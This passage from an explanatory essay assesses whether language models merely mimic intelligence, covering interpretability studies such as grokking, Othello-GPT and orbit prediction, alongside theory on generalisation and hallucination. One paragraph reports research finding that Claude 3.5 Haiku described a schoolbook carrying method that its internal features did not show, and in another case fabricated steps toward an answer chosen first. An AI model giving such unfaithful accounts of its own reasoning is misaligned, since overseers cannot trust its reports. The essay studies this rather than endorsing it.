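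Learned systems have also improved without such tools. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus published lists of mistakes by early GPT models, and that later versions soon stopped making most of them. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, which he has called a pure LLM, but replied that the underlying problem remained.

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader case against building human knowledge into AI systems. He argued that search and learning, general methods that can exploit more computing power, eventually outperform that approach. On this view, search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's success, but this doesn't justify programming in what experts know. Marcus counts AlphaGo among the neurosymbolic successes, so the two sides partly disagree about what to call the same program.

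Marcus's argument does little to support the mimicry claim, even if he is right about the source of the gains. He doesn't think tools are a way of faking intelligence. In a May 2026 post, he called the use of harnesses and symbolic tools a vindication and denied seeing it as a failure. If adding symbolic parts makes systems more capable and more general, their presence is no reason to expect progress to stop.

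An AI system's abilities and dangers come from its learned and hand-written parts working together. AlphaGo Zero's network is rated 3,055 on its own, but a human opponent plays against the full system, which is rated 5,185. Similarly, if an agent deletes a company's customer records, the loss is the same even if a hand-written program executed the command. The hand-written parts can even add to the danger, because a model without a scaffold can only produce text.

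### Veres's argument from Python

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) starts from the fact that LLMs can write Python. It responds to researchers who took the success of neural networks as evidence that human language doesn't depend on symbolic rules. Hinton, for example, called machine translation the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI.

Veres argues that this inference is unsound because it would also imply that Python doesn't depend on symbolic rules. Networks also write computer code with very few syntax errors. In one test, only about 3% of a model's solutions to introductory programming problems failed because of them. Yet Python does depend on symbolic rules, since people wrote down its grammar, which defines exactly what counts as, say, a valid "if" statement. So a network's success at a task is no evidence about whether the thing it imitates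 depends on rules. Veres calls such networks "universal mimics" and proposes renaming language models "corpus models", after the collections of text they learn from.

This is a good argument against the inference that Veres attacks. But it concerns what we can learn about human language from LLMs, and it doesn't show any limit on what LLMs can do. It also conflicts with the third step of the mimicry claim. In Veres's account, the models write valid Python even though nobody gave them its grammar, so they have no programmed logic to fall back on.

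Veres thought that the models of the time had little or no grasp of what code does. Researchers asked a model with 137 billion parameters to predict a program's output in two test cases. It got both right 8.6% of the time when it saw only the code, and 10.2% of the time when it saw only an example of an input and output. These results are too old to settle anything about current models. In *November Inflection*, a programmer with almost four decades of experience describes giving up writing code by hand in late 2025. But agents can now run their code and read the error messages, so their success doesn't by itself show how much the model can work out without that feedback.

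A defender of Veres could point to Python's `:=` operator, added in 2019. A person who has never seen it can look it up in the official grammar and use it correctly, while a model trained only on older code and working without tools has no reason to consider it valid. An agent using the same model can search for the documentation, which then becomes part of its input, or try the operator and see whether the interpreter accepts it.

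The argument also can't show that a network has *not* learned rules. Veres allows that a network might implement a grammar's rules in its own hardware, and then it would not be an alternative to a rule-based theory. He thinks this is unlikely, but at a key point he stipulates that the grammar is "by hypothesis, not learned".

*Modelling Language* (2024) takes the opposite view. Researchers have found that parts of LLMs track syntactic relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, and the paper considers this a good initial reason to think that LLMs can serve as models of a language. Veres responded to similar findings by arguing that detecting a structure inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. That is a fair objection to studies that only look for structure, but researchers can also alter the structure and see whether the output changes.

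## What do trained networks contain, memorised patterns or working procedures?

Veres objects that finding a structure inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, and this applies to a lot of research on what networks learn. Studies that address this objection by also altering the structure have found exact procedures in some networks and loose collections of rules of thumb in others.

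### Probing and intervention

As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, layer by layer, called *activations*. Unlike the parameters, they differ from one input to the next. To test whether activations carry some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, a researcher can record them for thousands of words and train a small separate model, a *probe*, to predict the part of speech from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations seem to contain that information.

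The result may only show that the probe is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang checked this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by training probes to predict random labels for words as well as their parts of speech. A flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but also 92.8% of the random labels. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. Belinkov adds in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a probe can extract a lot of information even from random features, so a score means little without that baseline.

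A probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't need for its task. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property with high accuracy even when the task didn't require it. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed probe shows only that the information isn't available in linear form at the point where the researchers looked.

Interventions give stronger evidence. Researchers can set some activations to zero or to their average value (ablation), or overwrite them with activations from a different input (patching). If changing only the activations that the probe classifies as "noun" makes a model handle the word as a verb, the model was using those activations.

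### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of a trained network. The network is a tiny one-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all LLMs) trained to add modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

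The network soon got every training pair right and nearly all the unseen pairs wrong, so it had memorised its examples. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the parameters what the network was doing. It converts numbers into angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes a rotation of *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn. Full turns don't change an angle, so numbers wrap around at 113 without a separate step.

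For example, 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. If *k* is 14, multiplying 100 by 14 gives 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113, so 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn. In the same way, 30 becomes 81/113. These add up to 125/113, or one full turn plus 12/113. That is also the angle for 17, because 14 × 17 is 238, which leaves a remainder of 12.

The network stores the sines and cosines of the angles, not the angles themselves, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

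cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For each possible answer, it then computes the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine is 1 if they match and lower if they don't. A single frequency can't separate the right answer clearly from all the others. At *k* = 14, for instance, 25 scores almost as high as 17. The network used five frequencies and added up the results. With equal weights, which is a simplification, the scores for three possible answers to 100 + 30 are:

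| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Ablations confirmed this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the layer's 512 neurons (units that each compute one activation) with trigonometric formulas. This left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. When they instead removed the part of the layer's activations that carried the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

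The network learned the trigonometric procedure through ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, plus *weight decay*, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. The procedure developed between then and about pass 9,400, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorised answers were still interfering. Both methods gave the right answers on the training pairs, but the procedure did so with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs then jumped.

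The networks never began to generalise without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simpler solutions. With enough training data, the loss fell on seen and unseen pairs together. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks generalise using a different algorithm for the same task, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock". They also found that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

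This result clearly shows that error reduction can produce a working procedure, but not how often it does. The network was very small, the task had an exact mathematical solution, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### How language models add

LLMs seem to do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without written working or a calculator. To find the relevant parts of a model, the researchers ran it on one problem, replaced some of its activations with those from another, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of performance on these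 problems. In each of its middle and later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number in the problem fell within a certain range, or was even. Many of them slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. In "226 − 68 =", the right answer, 158, got the highest score because many small boosts added up. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to types like these. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorisation.

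They tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they switched off the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. Switching off neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem did much more damage. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training showed that the heuristics built up gradually from early on, with no sign of the kind of takeover that Nanda and colleagues had seen.

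The trigonometric network also adds up small contributions, one from each frequency, but its five cosines all equal 1 only for the correct answer, whatever the two numbers are. A collection of range and parity detectors is not guaranteed to pick out the right answer every time, and the Llama model got some problems wrong. Those problems matched more heuristic neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was weaker.

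Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, so they may have imposed human ideas on the network. Their models also treated multi-digit numbers as single tokens. A model that splits numbers up might learn something closer to the pencil-and-paper method, which needs separate digits.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers using a mixture of exact and approximate steps. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from about 30 million *features*, patterns of activation that often correspond to something a person can recognise, and traced how the features affected each other. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have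 a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The same addition machinery was also active in very different contexts, which suggests that it is more than a list of stored sums.

When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the 6 and the 9 and then carried the 1, which is the method taught in schools. The features showed no such procedure. Presumably the model had learned the explanation from people's descriptions of how they add. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another case from the same research, in which the model settled on the final number first and then filled in steps that led to it. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what it computed.

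### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can learn a *world model*, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes that the network uses to produce its outputs. The test used the board game Othello, which, unlike arithmetic, has a changing position to keep track of. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without a board or any rules, and had to predict the next move.

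On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised its training games.

They then used probes to look for the board. Linear probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty more than 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random parameters. Flexible probes had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

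Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the model. They altered its activations until the probe indicated that a particular square had changed, for example from white to black, and then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have seen any of those boards in training, so this result is hard to explain by memory of similar positions.

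Later work suggested that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. Linear probes had worked poorly when trained to detect black discs, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to detect the discs of the player whose turn it is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and reported recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, with very similar features across the models.

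Other researchers doubt that the network understands the board very deeply. According to Nikankin and colleagues, another group found that Othello-GPT works out legal moves with many separate heuristics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network uses the state of the board when it learns something new. They retrained Othello models on small sets of new examples, in which all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label, and then checked whether the models treated such sequences alike.

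On this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and the same kind of network without that training scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score. In a related test, networks retrained to output the board often got it wrong, but the boards they produced allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones.

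These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A network can use a representation of the board to find legal moves without defaulting to that representation when it learns a new task. Its training rewarded only legal next moves, and it had the full list of earlier moves at every turn, so distinguishing two boards that allowed the same next moves brought little benefit.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

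Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planetary orbits are ellipses, which allowed him to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

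The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average). They then trained it on the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and had it predict the force at the rest, but these predictions were poor.

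They also retrained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, and ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when they ran it on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test was fair. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

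This is strong evidence that near-perfect prediction doesn't require knowing the laws that produced the data. But Kepler had already shown that orbits can be predicted without reference to forces. The test can also show only that a network hasn't learned a particular world model. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, it can't identify what the network learned instead.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token's representation started as random numbers, so neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network's internal map matched the true coordinates poorly, with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared on it as four blurry clouds. Newton's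 law depends on distance, which a network can't compute without accurate positions.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks learned to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The researchers then limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

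next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only the last few positions can't reliably fit a whole ellipse, so it needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. With this restriction, the transformers developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

The networks that learned ellipses and the ones that learned forces were all trained to predict the next position. Which of the two a network learned depended on how much of the past it had access to. But Liu and colleagues knew Newton's laws when they chose that restriction, and they used idealised orbits around a fixed sun. A scientist looking for an unknown law might not know which restriction to impose.

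### Inside Claude

Work on large commercial models gives a less complete picture, because nobody can trace everything that happens in them, but some of the interventions are convincing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas, which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not need. When they replaced it with the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

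Lindsey and colleagues also found a kind of planning. They had Claude continue a poem whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model produced the first word of the next line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". So a model that outputs one token at a time can still choose words to fit a later one. They warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so these examples show what it can do but not how it usually works.

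Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes as each input changes slightly, much like the gradient in training. As *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how a model's activations affect its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't done so. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

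Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, reports that many different tasks can use the same representation. For example, once "France" is active in the workspace, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. This is harder to explain as a store of separate associations than the Texas example, because several computations use the same representation.

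However, most of what the model does doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but according to the summary it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". If that is right, much ordinary conversation relies on more automatic processes, which would help explain why fluency is a poor guide to reasoning ability.

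Anthropic ran this study on its own model, whose parameters are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments. The work has had some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

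### Is it only imitation?

The second step of the mimicry claim is that reducing error only imitates intelligence. If this means that networks merely store and recombine patterns from their training data, the evidence contradicts it as a general rule. The modular addition network computes sums that it never saw in training, and Othello-GPT's predictions follow changes to its internal board even when the new board is impossible. (Whether procedures like these amount to understanding is a further, philosophical question.)

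A weaker version of the claim holds up better. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) argues that transformers rely *primarily* on surface statistics about which words occur together, and so fail to form consistent representations of the things they describe. The Texas and France experiments are evidence against this for some tasks. But the orbit model shows that a network can make very accurate predictions and still answer a closely related question very badly, and the arithmetic studies show that correct answers can come from a patchwork of partial rules. Nobody has measured what share of a current frontier model's abilities depends on each kind of mechanism.

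Training for low error doesn't by itself determine whether a network memorises patterns or learns a procedure. In these experiments, the outcome also depended on weight decay, the amount of data, how the designers represented numbers and how far back the network could look. A single model can also contain both kinds of mechanism, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it works out the last digit of a sum exactly and estimates the rest. So anyone who claims that a model "only imitates" has to check that claim separately for each skill.

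## What does low error guarantee about problems outside the training data?

The usual way to check a skill is to give the model new cases and count its mistakes. We can then use statistics to bound how far its future performance will differ from that count, provided that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Predicting its performance on cases from other sources requires further assumptions. The dispute over the fourth step of the mimicry claim, that success in narrow systems is no evidence about general intelligence, is largely about which assumptions are reasonable.

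### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a spam filter gets 217 out of 10,000 emails wrong, an error of 2.2%. If the testers drew those emails independently from the mail that the filter will handle, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error is far from the true one. For *n* test cases and a margin *t*:

chance of a gap of *t* or more ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nt*²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for *t*:

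*t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*) = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

So the true error is between 0.8% and 3.5%, within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. The formula doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it holds equally for a list of banned words and a network with a trillion parameters.

The filter must be finished before the test, and the emails must be new to it. If developers try many models on the same test and keep the best, its score will slightly overstate its accuracy, but by less than one might expect. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) consider picking the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test cases. They state that the gap between the measured and true error is below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability, though their formula gives 2.4. The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm,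 so testing many more models raises it only slightly.

Independence is harder to get with text because neighbouring words depend on each other, so 10,000 tokens from one novel are not 10,000 independent cases. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) derive a limit that accounts for this dependence using the *mixing time*, roughly how long a sequence takes to become independent of its starting point. All else equal, if their measure of mixing is four times as large, the same guarantee needs four times as much data. In their experiments on short stories, letting a model use more of the preceding text lowered its loss on both training and test data, but usually lowered the training loss more, which widened the gap between the two.

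The more serious problem is a change in the cases themselves. The filter's 217 mistakes might consist of 97 among 9,700 English emails (1%) and 120 among 300 Portuguese ones (40%). If the company opens an office in Brazil and half its mail is then in Portuguese, the error rate rises to 20.5%. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the old mix of mail but not to the new one. The error rate for a language that never appeared in the test could be anything from 0% to 100%.

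### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general guarantee about unseen cases. If a hidden rule labels ten objects "yes" or "no" and a learner has seen seven of the labels, there are eight ways to label the other three. Each unseen object is a "yes" in four of these and a "no" in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, any guess about an unseen object is right half the time, even if the first seven labels were all "yes". Averaged over every possible rule, a neural network does no better on unseen cases than a coin toss.

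The no-free-lunch theorem treats all rules as equally likely, and in such a world experience would be useless to people as well as machines. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every problem needs its own specially designed method, though people often conclude this. If they were right, success at Go would be no reason to expect success at anything else.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems have structure. They measure it with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data in some fixed programming language. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets often compress by far more, so they are unlike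 the typical dataset in Wolpert's average.

The reply also depends on learners favouring simple rules, and Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that networks do. They found that the probabilities versions of GPT-3 assigned to number sequences fell exponentially as the formulas generating the sequences got longer. One short formula, (2 + *i*) × *i*, generates 0, 3, 8, 15. Even GPT-2 models with random parameters tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. The researchers also trained networks designed for pictures on tables of data, such as airline delays, that they had rearranged into images. The networks predicted well, and an error limit based on their simplicity came close to explaining their actual test error.

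This is a good answer to anyone who cites no free lunch as proof that general learning is impossible. It doesn't show that a network will cope with any particular unfamiliar problem, because two equally simple rules can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. "All swans are white" and "all European swans are white" fit the same European observations. Goldblum and colleagues separate these two issues, and they note that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well, because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

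### Prediction and compression

Better prediction also means better compression. A method called arithmetic coding can store each token of a text in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that a model predicted for that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum of these values is the model's total cross-entropy loss on the text, measured in bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

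Whoever unpacks the file also needs the model, so a fair count includes the model's size. Memorising the answers adds a lot to that count. A table of all 12,769 sums in the modular addition task takes about 11 kilobytes, while the expression `(a+b)%113` takes nine characters. A learning algorithm that minimised the total description length would select the rule, which also gives correct answers for sums outside its training data.

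Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into an ideal predictor in 1964. It combines the predictions of every program that reproduces the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. If a process that a computer could simulate generates the data, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to a finite total, however long the sequence. The limit on that total is higher for processes that need longer programs. Marcus Hutter later extended the predictor into a theoretical agent, AIXI, which uses the same weighting to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

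These results count against the view that reducing prediction error is the wrong kind of process to produce intelligence, because in the ideal case it can supply everything an agent needs to know about its surroundings. But nobody can build the ideal predictor. Finding out whether a short program outputs the data requires running it, and some programs never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Real training can only approximate the ideal, and no theorem shows how close gradient descent on a large network comes to it.

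### Matching text over long passages

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* shows that a test able to tell a model's output from real text also provides a way to lower the model's loss. The proof doesn't need an ideal predictor. Suppose a test looks at passages of *k* tokens and flags the model's passages more often than real ones, by a margin α. Making the flagged passages somewhat less likely, and rescaling the rest, lowers the loss by at least α²/(4*k*) per token. For passages of 100 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 0.000025. The loss can't keep falling, so training at a suitable model size eventually produces a model whose output no such test can tell from real text by that margin.

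*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* makes several assumptions:

- The model is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It handles text one token at a time and carries a memory forward.
- Training finds the lowest loss possible for the network's size, which gradient descent may not do.
- The checker has a limited size and sees a limited stretch of text.
- The prompts come from the training distribution.

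The running time can also grow exponentially with the length of the passages. A writer can produce the line "the prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model completing the line must factor the number. The paper also leaves open how much training data this would take.

A related inequality in the paper limits a checker's margin to √(*k* × excess / 2), where *k* is the number of tokens and the excess is the model's loss per token above the floor. With the corrected estimate of Chinchilla's excess, about 0.16, the limit rises above 1 at 13 tokens and no longer restricts the margin. Chinchilla may well have matched real text over longer stretches, but this inequality can't guarantee it.

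### Combining skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use scaling laws to study what a falling loss implies about skills. They assume that understanding each piece of text requires a small, random set of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing what a permit is. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece of text, and that its errors on those questions closely track its excess loss.

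Under these assumptions, halving a model's excess loss guarantees that it will be at least as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Halving the excess loss again extends this guarantee to groups of four. In the original Chinchilla formula, making both the model and its data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

The result matters because skills can be combined in so many ways. There are about 416 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, roughly 300 times the number of tokens Chinchilla trained on. A model that was competent at even a tenth of these combinations could not have seen most of them in training. Arora and Goyal use this to argue against the "stochastic parrots" view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training data.

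Arora and Goyal's conclusion follows from assumptions about language that may not hold. Skills in real text come in clusters (legal vocabulary tends to appear with legal reasoning), so a model could do well on common combinations of skills and badly on unusual ones. The theory allows several clusters, such as science and finance, but can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. It also covers only new combinations in the same kind of text, and Arora and Goyal state that their measure of competence doesn't capture performance when the distribution of text changes.

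### Why general agents must contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what a system must have learned if it can achieve many different goals, rather than what low error leads to. They define a world model narrowly, as a good estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

Their agent has to pursue goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, including either-or goals. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If *P* is the true probability of some outcome, then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate whose error is at most

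√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps.

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot could be asked to choose between opening a stiff door at least 60 times in 100 attempts and opening it fewer than 60 times. If a push opens the door 70% of the time, a competent robot will choose the first goal. As the target is raised step by step, the point at which the robot switches to the second goal shows roughly what probability its choices imply. An agent whose choices were always nearly right would have to encode that probability somehow, whatever its training or design.

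The theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a follow-up from February 2026, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error also fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

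Agents that only need to achieve something with their next action are an exception. To turn on a light, for example, such an agent can pick the button most likely to work without estimating how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices imply nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

This is strong evidence against one version of the mimicry claim, that a system could become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning anything about how its environment works. But it concerns what a general agent must contain, so it can't show that lowering the loss will produce one. It also doesn't show that an agent uses the information to plan. The standard for having a "world model" is also modest here. By this standard, the transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly would have had an excellent model of how planets move, even though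 its force predictions were nonsense.

### Why a good predictor makes false statements

Language models often state falsehoods confidently. In one test, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some such errors follow from the statistics of pretraining, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

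Writing a true sentence is, in a sense, at least as hard as recognising one. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections, the rate at which a model generates false statements is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. For example, there are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, and no pattern connects names with the right one. A model that has never seen the date can't classify the candidates correctly, so it will also produce wrong dates.

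To estimate how often this happens, they use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the exact formula gives a minimum of 18%.

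The result depends on *calibration*, which means that a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Minimizing cross-entropy loss tends to make models calibrated. If biographies usually give a date after "was born on", a model can lower its loss by spreading its probability over plausible dates, and the sampling program then picks one of them. Answering "I don't know" would be more honest but would predict the text less well, so lowering the loss can conflict with being truthful.

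But the theorem allows for language models that don't make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that false statements persist after later training partly because benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the best strategy. If a benchmark deducted nine points for a wrong answer and gave one for a right answer, guessing would improve the expected score only above 90% confidence.

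An earlier paper also limits where the argument applies. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause false statements about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. A model can learn the rules of addition, but no rule would let it work out a stranger's birthday. Invented birthdays are therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason, and wrong sums need a different explanation.

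### Do associations reveal causes?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of cause and effect, has a more basic objection. *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him describing the products of deep learning as "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". The main argument for such a view, which comes from his work on causation, is that correlations in data don't establish what causes what.

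Suppose someone records a barometer and the weather for 100 days:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 20 days | 10 days |
| Needle not low | 5 days | 65 days |

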